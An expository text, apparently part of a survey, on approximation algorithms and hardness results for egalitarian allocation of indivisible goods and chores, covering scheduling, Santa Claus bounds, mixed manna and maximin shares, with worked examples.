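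Rounding the values keeps the table small but gives a slightly worse result. To test whether both agents can get T from 100 goods, one can round every value down to a multiple of T/10,000. Each agent loses at most 1% of T, and the table needs about 10,000 rows however many digits the values had. Horowitz and Sahni's scheduling method gives this kind of guarantee, and Schieber and colleagues note that it runs in polynomial time if the number of machines is fixed. *Learning-Augmented Approximation for Unrelated-Machines Makespan Scheduling* (2026) describes another method, by Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos. If nobody's burden may exceed T, each agent can take fewer than ten chores that have a burden of more than T/10 each. With a fixed number of agents, one can try every placement of those large chores and handle the small ones approximately.

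Another approach is to use a general-purpose solver. A constraint solver might test whether Ana and Ben can both have at least 6 by working out what that would require. Without p, Ana can reach 6 only by taking q and s without r, which leaves Ben with p and r, worth 0. So Ana must have p. Ben then needs q, and he falls below 6 if he also takes r. Ana must therefore take r, but p, r and s are worth only 5 to her. This shows that they can't both have at least 6, without listing the allocations. A branch-and-bound solver instead assigns objects one by one and abandons a partial allocation as soon as an optimistic estimate of what it can achieve is no better than the best allocation found so far. Both kinds of solver return a proven optimum when they finish. They often finish quickly on small instances, but in the worst case the time still grows exponentially.

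Deciding whether n identical agents can share a set of chores so that no one's burden exceeds B is the Bin Packing problem, with chores as items and agents as bins of capacity B. According to Dhar et al. (2026), solving it exactly takes about 2^m steps for m items. For forty chores and ten agents, that is about 10^12 steps, compared with 10^40 for checking every possible allocation.

For two identical agents, an even faster method is to split the list of numbers in half, compute all the sums within each half and look for a matching pair. This takes about 2^(m/2) steps. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model found an algorithm that needs 2^(0.49m) steps (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). With sixty numbers, the smaller exponent alone would save about a third of the steps.

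### How close a fast method can come

These results are little help with hundreds of agents. Finding an exact optimum with many agents is NP-hard even if every good is worth 0, 1 or 2. But if all agents have the same valuation, polynomial-time algorithms can get within a factor 1 + ε of the optimum for every fixed ε > 0. *Submodular Max-Min Allocation under Identical Valuations* (2026) credits Woeginger with such an approximation scheme for goods and notes that chores have one too. The difficulty of getting good ratios therefore comes from many agents having different valuations.

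The table shows the known results as of November 2026. In the restricted problems, each object has one fixed size, but some agents have no use for it if it is a good, or can't take it if it is a chore.

| | Best polynomial-time factor | Impossible unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Chores, any values | 2 − 1/n | anything below 3/2 |
| Chores, restricted | 2 − 1/n | anything below 3/2 |
| Goods, any values | about m^ε, for any fixed ε > 0 | anything below 2 |
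| Goods, restricted | 4 + ε | anything below 2 |

For chores, the factor applies to burdens, so if the egalitarian value is −10, a 2-approximation leaves nobody below −20.

### Chores as jobs on machines

With only chores, the agents are the machines of the factory and the chores are its jobs, with chore o taking −u(i, o) hours on machine i. In symbols:

min over i of u(i, A_i) = − ( max over i of the hours of work on machine i )

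So E is the negative of the earliest possible finishing time. Schedulers call machines unrelated when a job's time can vary from machine to machine in any way, just as agents can dislike the same chore to different degrees.

Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos's algorithm starts from a guess T for the best finishing time and discards every pairing in which a single job would take longer than T on a machine. It then solves a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that can be solved in polynomial time, to find a way to do every job with no machine working more than T hours, allowing jobs to be split between machines. If there is no solution, T was too small, and the algorithm tries a larger guess. Otherwise it assigns each split job to a single machine, giving each machine at most one job on top of its T hours. That job takes at most T hours because longer pairings were discarded, so every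 machine finishes by 2T. The smallest T for which the linear program has a solution is at most the optimal finishing time, so the algorithm's schedule takes at most twice the optimum.

The discarding step is essential. Suppose there are ten machines and one job, which takes ten hours on any of them. Without the step, a program that can split the job freely would give an answer of one hour per machine, although the true answer is ten. With it, any guess below ten hours leaves no machine that can take the job.

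In 2005 Shchepin and Vakhania improved the factor to 2 − 1/n, where n is the number of machines. This is 1.5 for two machines and 1.9 for ten, and it approaches 2 as n grows. Nobody has proved a constant factor below 2 since the original 1990 algorithm. *Diverse Schedules for Makespan Minimization on Unrelated Machines* confirmed this in October 2026, as did Schieber and colleagues in November.

### One puzzle behind both lower bounds

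The lower bounds for chores and for goods come from essentially the same construction, which uses a problem called 3-dimensional matching. Given equal numbers of singers, guitarists and drummers, and a list of trios willing to play together, the problem is to decide whether one can choose trios from the list so that every musician plays in exactly one. This is NP-hard. In the following list the answer is no, because only the third trio includes Bea, and it shares a musician with each of the others.

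| Trio | Singer | Guitarist | Drummer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | Gus | Dee |
| 2 | Ada | Hal | Eli |
| 3 | Bea | Gus | Eli |

Each trio becomes an agent. Each guitarist and each drummer becomes an object of size 1, intended for the trios that include that musician. A singer who appears in t trios contributes t − 1 objects of size 2, intended for those trios. In this example, Ada contributes one large object and Bea contributes none. The sizes always add up to twice the number of trios.

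Suppose every agent receives a total size of exactly 2, using only objects intended for it. The large objects then go to all but one of each singer's trios, and the remaining trio receives its own guitarist and drummer. These remaining trios use every musician once, so they solve the puzzle. Conversely, any solution to the puzzle gives an allocation in which every agent's total is exactly 2.

When the objects are treated as goods, each is worth its size to the trios it is intended for and nothing to the others, so the only values are 0, 1 and 2. The egalitarian value is 2 if the puzzle has a solution; otherwise some trio gets at most 1 in every allocation. In the example, trio 3 needs Gus and Eli, and whichever of the other two trios goes without the large object is left with a single small one. An algorithm with an approximation factor below 2 would find an allocation worth 2 whenever one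 exists, so it would solve the puzzle.

Treated as chores, the objects impose a burden equal to their size on the trios they are intended for and a burden of 3 on everyone else. If the puzzle has a solution, the chores can be assigned so that nobody's burden exceeds 2; otherwise somebody's is at least 3. In the example, only trio 1 can take Dee's chore without a burden of 3, and only trio 2 can take Hal's. One of these two trios must also take the large chore. The gap between 2 and 3 rules out approximation factors below 3/2. Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos proved the bound for chores, and Bezáková and Dani later proved the bound for goods. Bamas, Lindermayr and colleagues (2023) point out how similar the two proofs are in *Santa Claus meets Makespan and Matroids*.

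A one-unit change matters more for goods than for chores, because falling from 2 to 1 halves the result, while rising from 2 to 3 increases it by only half. This is why the lower bounds differ. The gap between the algorithms is far wider and has another cause.

### The configuration linear program for goods

The linear program that works for chores can greatly overestimate what the worst-off agent can get when the items are goods. Suppose ten agents share nine big goods, each worth 10 to everybody, and each agent also has a small good worth 1 to that agent alone. If the agents could split the goods, each could take nine tenths of a big good and their own small one, for a total of 10. With whole goods, at least one agent gets no big good and so receives at most 1.

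Bansal and Sviridenko introduced a stronger program, the configuration linear program, which gives out shares of whole bundles. Fix a target T. A configuration for agent i is any bundle C that i values at T or more. The variable x(i, C) is the share of that bundle that i receives, and the program looks for non-negative shares such that

- for every agent i, the sum of x(i, C) over all configurations C is at least 1
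- for every object o, the sum of x(i, C) over all agents i and all configurations C containing o is at most 1

An allocation that gives each agent one full bundle of whole goods worth at least T satisfies both conditions. The largest T for which the program has a solution, T*, is therefore at least E. The integrality gap is the largest possible value of T*/E, which is the most by which the program can overestimate E, as a ratio.

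In the example with ten agents, no target above 1 works. Every configuration would have to include a big good, so the agents would need ten big goods, and there are only nine. Prices give another way to prove this. Suppose a big good costs 1 and a small one costs nothing. Each agent then has to pay at least 1 for a configuration, which makes 10 in total, but all the goods together cost only 9. Whenever a target is too high, some set of prices gives a proof of this kind.

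The number of possible bundles is exponential, but a solver doesn't need to list them all. It uses prices to search repeatedly for the cheapest bundle that reaches the target for some agent. Finding such a bundle is a knapsack problem, which dynamic programming with rounded values solves accurately enough. As Boehmer and Huang explain, this computes T* to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time.

For goods of arbitrary value the program can still be wrong by a factor of order √m. A camp with ten squads, each with a corporal and ten soldiers, shows how:

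| Objects | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend passes | 9 | 10 to any corporal |
| Boots | 100 pairs, one for each soldier | 10 to that soldier, 1 to the squad's corporal |
| Spare boots | 10 pairs, one for each squad | 10 to any soldier in the squad |

All other values are zero. The configuration program has a solution with T = 10. Each corporal takes nine tenths of a pass and one tenth of the bundle of all ten soldiers' boots. Each soldier takes nine tenths of their own boots and one tenth of the spare pair. The shares of each object add up to at most one. But when objects must be allocated whole, one corporal gets no pass and can get value only from the soldiers' boots. If that corporal takes one pair, its owner can use the spare pair, but if the corporal takes two, a soldier is left with nothing. The egalitarian value is therefore 1, a tenth of the program's estimate.

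With k squads of k soldiers, the gap is k. The instance has k² + k agents and k² + 2k − 1 objects, so the gap grows like the square root of either number. Bansal and Sviridenko proved a gap of this order. Asadpour and Saberi nearly matched it with an algorithm that turns the program's solution into whole bundles and loses a factor of about √n, up to logarithmic factors.

### Below the square root

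Doing better requires following chains like the one from the corporal to the soldier to the spare boots, which can be much longer than in the camp example. *Better Trees for Santa Claus* (Bamas and Rohwedder, 2022) describes a special case made up almost entirely of such chains, in which every value is 0, 1 or infinite and the chains branch into trees. Bateni, Charikar and Guruswami solved this case approximately, and Chakrabarty, Chuzhoy and Khanna extended their approach to all additive values.

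The result is a factor of about m^ε for any fixed ε > 0. With a million objects, m^ε is 1,000 for ε = 1/2 and about 4 for ε = 1/10, leaving aside constants. But the exponent in the running time grows like 1/ε, so the algorithm takes longer to achieve a better factor. If ε shrinks as log log m / log m, then m^ε becomes log m and the algorithm achieves a factor polynomial in log m. The running time becomes quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows like a power of log m. For the special case with trees, Bamas and Rohwedder reduced the factor to a power of log log n in quasi-polynomial time.

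In October 2026, Vu and colleagues described the range between 2 and m^ε as still open, and Boehmer and Huang gave the same two bounds in November. Few researchers seem to think the true factor is near the top of this wide range. Bamas and colleagues consider a constant factor entirely plausible.

Schieber and colleagues measured how much of the difficulty lies in deciding who gets the large objects. They assume an oracle that identifies the agents who, in some optimal allocation, hold an object worth more than a chosen fraction of the optimum. It doesn't identify the objects. For goods, this information lowers the approximation factor to 2, and no polynomial-time algorithm can do better with the same information unless P = NP. For chores, the factor falls to √3, about 1.73. An algorithm could replace the oracle by trying every set of agents, which is practical for ten agents (1,024 sets)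 but not for a hundred.

Bamas and colleagues linked the two open problems directly by proving that if chores have a polynomial-time algorithm with factor 2 − 1/α, for some α of at least 2, then goods have one with factor α + ε. A 1.9-approximation for chores would give roughly a 10-approximation for goods, and a 1.5-approximation would give roughly a 2-approximation, matching the lower bound. Improving the factor for chores from 2 to 1.99 seems a small step, but it would settle whether goods have a constant-factor algorithm, which may be why no one has managed it since 1990. The converse is open except when only two non-zero values occur.

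### One fixed value per good

In the restricted Santa Claus problem, everyone who wants a good assigns it the same value. This excludes cases like the boots in the camp, which are worth 10 to one person and 1 to another. The configuration program makes a constant-factor approximation possible for the restricted problem.

In 2006, Bansal and Sviridenko first chose a bundle for each agent at random, using the program's shares as probabilities. Several agents could then pick the same good. To limit this, they used the Lovász Local Lemma, which shows that many unlikely events can all be avoided at once if each depends on only a few others. Their factor was of order log log n / log log log n, which grows very slowly. In 2008, Feige proved that an allocation within a constant factor exists, but his proof did not give a way to find it. Haeupler, Saha and Srinivasan later supplied the technique for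 finding one.

Asadpour, Feige and Saberi then showed that the integrality gap is at most 4, using a different method based on Penny Haxell's work on matchings. A good is big if it is worth at least T/4, enough to satisfy an agent alone, and small otherwise. Once every agent but one has either a big good or a bundle of small goods worth T/4, the method looks for a bundle for the last agent. If other agents hold some of those goods, it looks for another way to satisfy them, perhaps by passing big goods along a chain. If the replacement goods are also taken, it repeats the search for the agents who hold them. If the configuration program has a solution with target T, the search can't run out of goods, so a chain of exchanges eventually frees what the last agent needs.

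This search might take exponentially many steps. Annamalai, Kalaitzis and Svensson made it polynomial by accepting a factor of 12.33. Davies, Rothvoss and Zhang brought that down to 4 + ε by looking at the sets of agents who could all receive big goods at the same time. If one such set is larger than another, some agent from the larger set can always join the smaller one. Set systems with this exchange property, in which every subset of an allowed set is also allowed, are called matroids, and working with the matroid let them avoid tracking the chains of big goods explicitly. (Boehmer and Huang's survey of results lists them at 6 and gives the 4 to Cheng and Mao. Bamas and colleagues credit them with 4 + ε, for a more general problem that contains this one.)

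Since then, researchers have improved the bound on the integrality gap rather than the algorithm. Successive proofs lowered the bound to 3.833 and 3.808, and Haxell and Szabó used topology to reach 3.534 in *Improved Integrality Gap in Max-Min Allocation* (2022). They build a graph with a point for every agent and every smallest sufficient bundle for that agent, and join two points if they belong to different agents but share a good. An allocation is a choice of one point per agent with no two of them joined. A theorem of Aharoni guarantees such a choice if, for every group of agents, a number describing the connectivity of their part of the graph is at least the size of the group. One can bound that number from below by repeatedly removing a joined pair and all its neighbours and counting the removals.

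In November 2026, Boehmer and Huang noticed that later removals destroy more and more of the graph, and that it is better to stop early and bound what is left in another way. A simple version of their argument shows that the gap is at most 3.5, and a finer one lowers this to 3.4. The gap is at least 2, because Chan, Tang and Wu have an example where it equals 2.

The bound of 3.4 gives a range for the value of the best allocation but does not produce the allocation. If the program returns T* = 34, the officer knows that the egalitarian value is between 10 and 34, but the best polynomial-time algorithm guarantees only an allocation worth about 8.5.

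For restricted chores, too, algorithms can estimate the best finishing time more closely than they can achieve it. A configuration here is a set of jobs that one machine can finish within T hours. Svensson (2010), in *Santa Claus Schedules Jobs on Unrelated Machines*, adapted the search for goods to this problem and showed that the gap is at most 33/17, about 1.94. Jansen and Rohwedder improved the bound to 11/6, about 1.83, and the true gap is between 3/2 and 11/6. According to *From Estimates to Schedules* (2026), polynomial-time algorithms can estimate the best finishing time within a factor of 11/6, but still produce schedules only within a factor of 2 − 1/n. When a job's time can vary freely between machines, *Integrality gap preserving reductions* (2026) notes that the gap is already 2, so the configuration program gives no better ratio than the simpler program of 1990.

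## Why ratio guarantees fail when goods and chores are mixed

Polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee some factor of the optimum when the objects are all goods or all chores. When goods and chores are mixed, no such algorithm can guarantee any factor unless P = NP, even for two agents with identical valuations.

### Totals that nearly cancel

If all objects are goods and the egalitarian value is positive, it is at least as large as the smallest positive value anyone places on an object, because everyone must hold something they want. If all objects are chores and the egalitarian value is negative, the worst-off agent bears at least one whole chore. So the optimum is either zero or comparable to some agent's value for a single object. We can also easily tell whether it is zero by checking, for goods, whether every agent can have a different good that they want and, for chores, whether every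 object has an agent who doesn't mind it.

When goods and chores are mixed, guaranteeing even a small fraction of the optimum can require finding the exact optimum. Suppose Cara and Dan both value each of two goods at 1,000,001 and each of two chores at −1,000,000. The best allocation gives each of them one good and one chore, so each has a total value of 1. To guarantee half the optimum, an allocation must give each of them at least 0.5, which means at least 1 because all totals are whole numbers. The same is true for a thousandth of the optimum, or any other positive fraction.

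The formula for the ratio also fails when the optimum and the result have opposite signs. If the worst-off agent could have 1 and an algorithm leaves them at −3, the optimum divided by the result is −1/3. That is less than 2, so the result counts as a 2-approximation under a literal reading of the usual definition. Kulkarni, Mehta and Taki (2020), in *Indivisible Mixed Manna*, avoid this with a definition that depends on the sign of the optimum. For a factor α between 0 and 1, the result must be at least α times the optimum if the optimum is not negative, and at least 1/α times the optimum if it is negative. With α = 1/2, the result must be at least 5 if the optimum is 10, and at least −20 if the optimum is −10. If the optimum is 0, the result must also be 0, whatever α is.

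### Two agents and two chores

The hardness proof is another reduction from Partition. It doubles every number in the Partition list, which doesn't change the answer, and creates a good for each, worth the doubled number to both agents. With 2B as the total value of the goods, the proof then adds two chores, each worth −(B − 1) to both agents. All the objects together are worth 2B − 2(B − 1) = 2, so the smaller of the two agents' totals is at most 1.

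If the goods split evenly, each agent can take goods worth B and one chore, for a total of exactly 1.

Suppose instead that they don't split evenly. If each agent takes one chore, one of them has goods worth at most B − 1 and therefore a total of at most 0. If one agent takes both chores and all the goods, the other has nothing and gets 0. If one agent takes both chores but the other holds at least one good, that good is worth at least 2, so the agent with the chores gets at most 2 − 2 = 0. The smaller total is therefore never positive. Giving everything to one agent achieves 0, so the egalitarian value is 0.

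For example, goods worth 2, 4, 6 and 8 add up to 20, so B = 10 and the chores are worth −9 each. If one agent gets the goods worth 2 and 8, the other gets those worth 4 and 6, and they take one chore each, both agents end up with a total value of 1.

Goods worth 2, 2 and 8 add up to 12, so B = 6 and the chores are worth −5 each. No group of these goods is worth 6. Up to swapping the agents, these are all the allocations:

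| First agent's chores | First agent's goods | First total | Second total | Smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 8 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| one | 8, 2 | 5 | −3 | −3 |
| one | 8, 2, 2 | 7 | −5 | −5 |
| both | 8, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 8, 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| both | 8 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| both | 2, 2 | −6 | 8 | −6 |
| both | 2 | −8 | 10 | −8 |
| both | none | −10 | 12 | −10 |

The fifth row shows why the proof doubles the numbers. Without doubling, the goods would be worth 1, 1 and 4, and the two chores −2 each. One agent could take a good worth 1 and the other everything else, for 1 + 4 − 4 = 1. Both would have 1 even though the goods can't be split into two sets of equal value.

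Now suppose that a polynomial-time algorithm had some finite ratio guarantee. Its allocation would have a positive smaller total when the egalitarian value is 1, but not when the value is 0, because then no allocation has one. One could therefore solve Partition by running the algorithm and checking whether the smaller total is positive. This argument holds for any finite factor, even one that grows with the number of objects, as the best known factor for goods does.

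### Maximin shares in mixtures

The construction is essentially one that Kulkarni and colleagues devised for maximin shares. In their version, the goods' values are the original Partition numbers, and each chore's disutility is 1/4 less than half the sum of those numbers. Multiplying all values and disutilities by four gives an instance of the kind above.

An agent's maximin share is the egalitarian value among n copies of that agent. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that, for every α in (0, 1], it is NP-hard to find an allocation that gives everyone a fraction α of their share. This holds even for two identical agents, who can always both receive their full share. Because identical agents' share equals their egalitarian value, it is also NP-hard to find an allocation that achieves a fraction α of the egalitarian value. The approximation schemes for identical agents who divide only goods or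 only chores therefore can't extend to all mixtures unless P = NP.

When agents value items differently, it may be impossible to give everyone their full maximin share even with only goods, and with a mix of goods and chores it may be impossible to give everyone any positive fraction of it. Kulkarni and colleagues show the latter by adding chores to a known instance with three agents and twelve goods. Each agent can divide the goods into three bundles worth 4,055,000 each, but no allocation gives all three agents that much. Adding three chores worth −4,054,999.75 each reduces every agent's maximin share to 0.25.

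Suppose every agent could have a positive total. Some agent has goods worth less than 4,055,000, and since goods have whole-number values, those goods can't outweigh even one chore. The other two agents must therefore take all three chores. Three goods are never worth 4,055,000, so outweighing each chore takes at least four goods, or twelve in all. But the first agent must hold at least one good, which leaves only eleven. Some agent therefore ends up at zero or below, and no positive fraction of the shares is achievable. In the original instance, someone might fall short by only one point in four million, but the chores cancel nearly all the value and leave that shortfall in place.

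The share can also be relaxed through an ordinal approximation, in which each agent imagines sorting the objects into more bundles than there are agents. This lowers the threshold when the objects are goods, but *Ordinal Maximin Share Approximation for Chores* (2022) shows that mixed instances need not have an allocation that meets any such threshold either.

In some restricted cases, every agent can receive their full maximin share. Hsu (2024), in *Existence of MMS Allocations of Mixed Manna*, proves this for instances with at most five more objects than agents, provided there are at most three agents, or some agent's share is not negative, or every agent regards every object as a chore. *Maximin share allocations for two types of items* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for instances with one kind of good and one kind of chore, even if agents differ in how strongly they like the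 good and dislike the chore.

### Two conditions that make shares tractable

For general additive values, Kulkarni and colleagues obtain an algorithm under two conditions:

- the number of agents is a fixed constant
- for every agent, the total value of all objects, ignoring its sign, is at least τ times the smaller of two sums, the agent's goods and the agent's chores (also without its sign), for some fixed τ > 0

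Ana's overall total of 10 is 2.5 times her smaller sum, the 4 points of her chores. Ben's overall total of 5 is about 0.6 times his smaller sum of 8. In the hard instances, the total is 2 and the chores add up to 2(B − 1), so the ratio is 1/(B − 1). This approaches zero as B grows, so no fixed positive τ is a lower bound on the ratio in all of these instances.

Given a target α and an error ε, the algorithm either finds an allocation that gives everyone at least α − ε of their share or correctly reports that no allocation gives everyone at least α. Any allocation it finds is also approximately Pareto-optimal. The algorithm tries every placement of the large objects, divides the small ones with a linear program, and rounds the solution.

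The second condition limits the number of large objects by bounding both sums. When an agent's values are scaled so that all objects together are worth n or −n, the smaller of the two sums is at most n/τ and the larger at most n + n/τ. Without the condition, a total of n could come from thousands of large goods offset by thousands of large chores. Even with the condition, the algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest. Its running time contains a power of 2 whose exponent grows like n³ log n divided by the square of the error. With five agents and an error of 0.1, the exponent is already in the tens of thousands.

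Dropping either condition makes the problem NP-hard again for every factor. An instance with two identical agents proves this for the second condition. For the first, Kulkarni and colleagues keep the two chores and add many agents, each with a small good, until the overall total is large enough. This step of the published proof is weak because the number of extra agents grows with the Partition numbers. Twenty-digit numbers would need something like 10^20 agents, so the construction would not take polynomial time. Starting from 3-Partition repairs the proof. That problem asks whether 3k numbers split into k triples with equal sums, and it is NP-hard even for short numbers. The same idea then works with a polynomial number of agents, using k chores instead of two and first multiplying the numbers by k.

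### Turning chores into goods

A second result by the same researchers allows any number of agents but requires them to be identical. *On the PTAS for Maximin Shares in an Indivisible Mixed Manna* (Kulkarni, Mehta and Taki, 2021) gives an approximation scheme that works when the absolute value of the maximin share is at least 1/ρ of the total absolute value of all goods or of all chores, for a fixed ρ. Because identical agents' maximin share equals the egalitarian value, the scheme approximates the egalitarian value whenever it isn't too close to zero.

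One method replaces each chore with n − 1 goods of the same size, each of which excuses its holder from the chore. No agent may hold two of the goods for the same chore, so exactly one agent holds none and has to do it. This raises every agent's total by the same amount, the combined burden of all the chores, so the best allocation remains the best.

With two agents there is one copy per chore, so the restriction on copies has no effect. The instance with values 2, 4, 6, 8, −9 and −9 becomes a division of goods worth 2, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 9, and the optimum rises from 1 to 19. An algorithm for goods that gives the worst-off agent 18 achieves about 95% of this optimum, but subtracting the 18 points added by the conversion leaves that agent with a value of 0 in the original instance.

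In general, let V be the combined burden of the chores and E the egalitarian value, and suppose that E is positive. An algorithm that loses a fraction δ in the version with goods returns at least

(1 − δ)(E + V) − V = E − δ(E + V)

in the original. If V is at most ρE, the loss is at most δ(1 + ρ)E. With ρ = 3, a loss of 1% among the goods becomes at most 4% of E, and one can make δ smaller to compensate. In the hard instances V is 2(B − 1) times E, so δ would have to shrink as the numbers grow, and the scheme's running time would grow out of control.

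The requirement on E is strict when there are many agents. If agents are identical, no allocation can give each of them more than an equal share of the total value, so with 100 agents and ρ = 10, a positive E meets the requirement only if the goods are worth at least eleven times as much as the chores. The method also doesn't extend to agents with different valuations, because each agent's total would rise by a different amount and the worst-off agent might change.

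### Other ways to measure closeness

The signed ratio covers every instance and doesn't change when everyone's values are multiplied by the same number, but it allows almost no error near zero. The table compares it with an additive guarantee of one object in an instance where the largest object is worth 100 points in absolute value.

| Egalitarian value | Lowest total allowed with α = 1/2 | Lowest total allowed within one object |
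|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −99 |
| 0 | 0 | −100 |
| −1 | −2 | −101 |
| −100 | −200 | −200 |

In *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations*, Fitzsimmons, Viswanathan and Zick (2024) choose not to discuss approximation for mixtures of goods and chores. They point out that the optimal minimum utility can be positive while many allocations have a negative minimum utility, and they consider only exact algorithms and NP-hardness. This avoids an artificial definition of approximation, but it leaves open whether a fast algorithm can get close to the optimum when finding it exactly is NP-hard.

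Vu and colleagues keep the ratio but state their impossibility results for mixtures only for instances whose optimum is promised to be non-negative or positive. This restriction strengthens the results, since a problem that is hard on a narrow class is also hard on any wider one. They show that, for objects whose values interact, no finite ratio is possible even if the optimum is known to be 1. Knowing the optimum doesn't help find the allocation in the additive instances above either, because one can run an algorithm that relies on the promise on any list of numbers, stop it after its time limit, and check whether both totals are positive.

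A promise is less useful for running an algorithm because it may be hard to check. For identical agents, the egalitarian value is at least zero exactly when all the objects together are worth at least zero, since one agent can then take everything. When agents differ, even the sign of the egalitarian value is hard to determine. Suppose Cara and Dan share two debts and four goods, which are worth 2, 4, 6 and 8 to both of them. The first debt is worth −10 to Cara and −50 to Dan, and the second is worth −50 to Cara and −10 to Dan. Anyone who takes a debt they value at −50 ends up below zero even with all the goods. To avoid a negative total for either agent, each must therefore take the debt they value at −10, and the goods must be split evenly. Deciding whether an even split exists is, in general, the Partition problem again.

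Additive guarantees avoid the problem that ratios have when the optimum is zero. In *Additive Approximation Schemes for Load Balancing Problems*, Buchem, Rohwedder and colleagues (2020) state that if it is NP-complete to decide whether the optimum is zero, no multiplicative guarantee is possible, but an additive one may be. One of their examples is assigning jobs to identical machines to minimize the gap between the longest and shortest workloads. Giving each job to the least busy machine keeps the error within the length of the longest job, and their algorithm reduces it to any fixed fraction of that length in polynomial time.

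All their jobs have positive length, but their scheme also covers maximizing the smallest workload. For two identical agents, one can turn chores into goods, apply the scheme, and translate the result back. This translation preserves additive errors, so an error of three points among the goods is still three points in the mixture, but it doesn't preserve ratios. Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi allow a larger error, one whole object, but their guarantee holds for any number of agents and any additive values.

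An additive guarantee can leave an agent with a negative total even when every agent could have had a positive one. Suppose two agents divide objects worth 2, 4, 6, 8, −9 and −9. Both could get a total of 1, but a guarantee that allows an error as large as the largest absolute value of an object, here 9, permits a smaller total of −8. An algorithm could therefore give one agent the good worth 2 and a chore, for a total of −7, and the other agent the rest, for a total of 9.

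## The optimum when objects can be divided, and how few need to be

An algorithm can't compute the egalitarian value E quickly unless P = NP. To come within one object of E, it can instead compute a target: the highest possible value of the smallest total any agent receives when objects can be split. This target is never below E, because agents can still receive only whole objects when splitting is allowed. Some allocation reaches the target while splitting very few objects.

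### Two linear programs

Let x(i, o) be the share of object o that goes to agent i, and suppose that half an object is worth half its value, for chores as well as goods. The first linear program chooses the shares and a number z so that z is as large as possible, subject to these conditions:

- for every agent i, the sum of x(i, o) · u(i, o) over all objects o is at least z
- for every object o, the sum of x(i, o) over all agents i is exactly 1
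- no share is negative

The program is linear whatever the signs of the values u(i, o), because these are fixed numbers. A solver can therefore find z as quickly for a mix of goods and chores as for either alone, even though mixing them rules out ratio guarantees for whole objects.

When all the objects are universal chores, everyone has the same total at the optimum, since otherwise the worst-off agents could pass a small part of a chore to somebody better off. With goods, the totals can differ. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one agent wants only the first of two goods and two others want only the second. The first agent gets all of the first good, and the other two get half of the second each.

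The program's objective, like the egalitarian value, depends only on the smallest total, so an optimal solution can give other people less than they could have had. Suppose Ana values p and q at 8 and 5, Ben values them at 6 and 7, and Cara values only a third good, which is worth 6 to her and nothing to the others. Cara can't get more than 6, so z is 6. A solver may then give Ana 7/26 of p and 10/13 of q, and Ben the rest, which comes to exactly 6 each, although they would get 8 and 7 if Ana took all of p and Ben all of q.

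Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi repair this with a second program. It takes the totals from the first solution as minimum requirements and maximises the sum of everyone's totals:

- maximise the sum of x(i, o) · u(i, o) over all agents and objects
- subject to every agent's total being at least what the first solution gave that agent, with the same conditions on shares as before

The first solution meets these requirements, so the second program always has a solution. That solution is fractionally Pareto-optimal, meaning that no allocation, even one that splits objects, makes some agent better off and none worse off. Any such improvement would also meet the requirements and have a larger sum. In the example, the second program raises Ana to 8 and Ben to 7. It doesn't spread a surplus evenly, though, so in the instance with Eva, Cara may still get all ten objects.

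### Agents' weights

Fractional Pareto-optimality is stricter than Pareto-optimality among whole allocations, as the full instance with Ana and Ben shows. If Ana takes p and s and Ben takes q and r, their totals are 9 and 1, and no other allocation of whole objects makes one of them better off without making the other worse off. But Ana could take r, which she minds less than Ben does, in return for four-fifths of q. Her total would stay at 9 and his would rise to 1.4.

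The stricter condition is also easier to check. *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, 2019) gives a polynomial-time test for it. Testing Pareto-optimality among allocations that keep every object whole is co-NP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time test unless P = NP.

A characterisation that Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi take from Varian (1975), in *Two problems in the theory of fairness*, turns the condition into a statement about weights. An allocation is fractionally Pareto-optimal exactly when there is a positive weight λ_i for each agent such that the allocation maximises the weighted sum of totals:

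λ_1 · (total of agent 1) + ... + λ_n · (total of agent n)

This sum has a separate part for each object, so maximising it requires giving each object only to agents with the highest λ_i · u(i, o). Agents can therefore share an object only if they tie for the highest value.

One direction of the proof is immediate, because an improvement that hurts nobody would increase any sum with positive weights. The other direction resembles the no-arbitrage argument for currency markets, in which exchange ratios yield a set of prices if no cycle of trades makes a profit. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, who prove the result for mixtures of goods and chores, fix one agent's weight at 1 and set every other agent's weight to the smallest product of exchange ratios along any chain of trades from the first agent.

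The weights have to be positive. In the example with Cara, a weight of 1 for her and 0 for the others is enough to prove that z can't exceed 6. But with zero weights for Ana and Ben, every division of p and q between them gives the same weighted sum, so the first program can leave them with a bad division.

### Ana and Ben with divisible objects

With two agents only the ratio of the weights matters, so one can find every efficient allocation by raising that ratio from zero. Ana always gets s, since she likes it and Ben doesn't. As Ben's weight grows relative to hers, the other objects change hands one at a time:

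| Ben's weight divided by Ana's | Ana holds | Ben holds | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2/3 | p, q, s | r | 14 and −6 |
| 2/3 to 5/7 | p, q, r, s | nothing | 10 and 0 |
| 5/7 to 4/3 | p, r, s | q | 5 and 7 |
| above 4/3 | r, s | p, q | −3 and 13 |

At each boundary the two agents tie for one object and can share it in any proportion. Ana is ahead in the second row and behind in the third, so their totals must be equal for some division of q, the object they share at the boundary between those rows. If Ben's share of q is b, Ana has 10 − 5b and Ben has 7b, and these are equal when b = 5/6. Ana gets p, r, s and a sixth of q, Ben gets the rest of q, and each has a total of 35/6, or about 5.83.

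Weights of 7 for Ana and 5 for Ben certify that this is the optimum:

| | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × Ana's value | 56 | 35 | −28 | 7 |
| 5 × Ben's value | 30 | 35 | −30 | −10 |

The larger entries in each column add up to 56 + 35 − 28 + 7 = 70, so seven times Ana's total plus five times Ben's can't exceed 70 in any allocation. If both totals were above 35/6, this weighted sum would be above 12 × 35/6 = 70, so the smaller total is at most 35/6. With whole objects the best smaller total is 5, so the worse-off agent gets 5/6 of a point less than when objects can be divided. The loss can be much larger, as with the single ten-hour job on ten machines.

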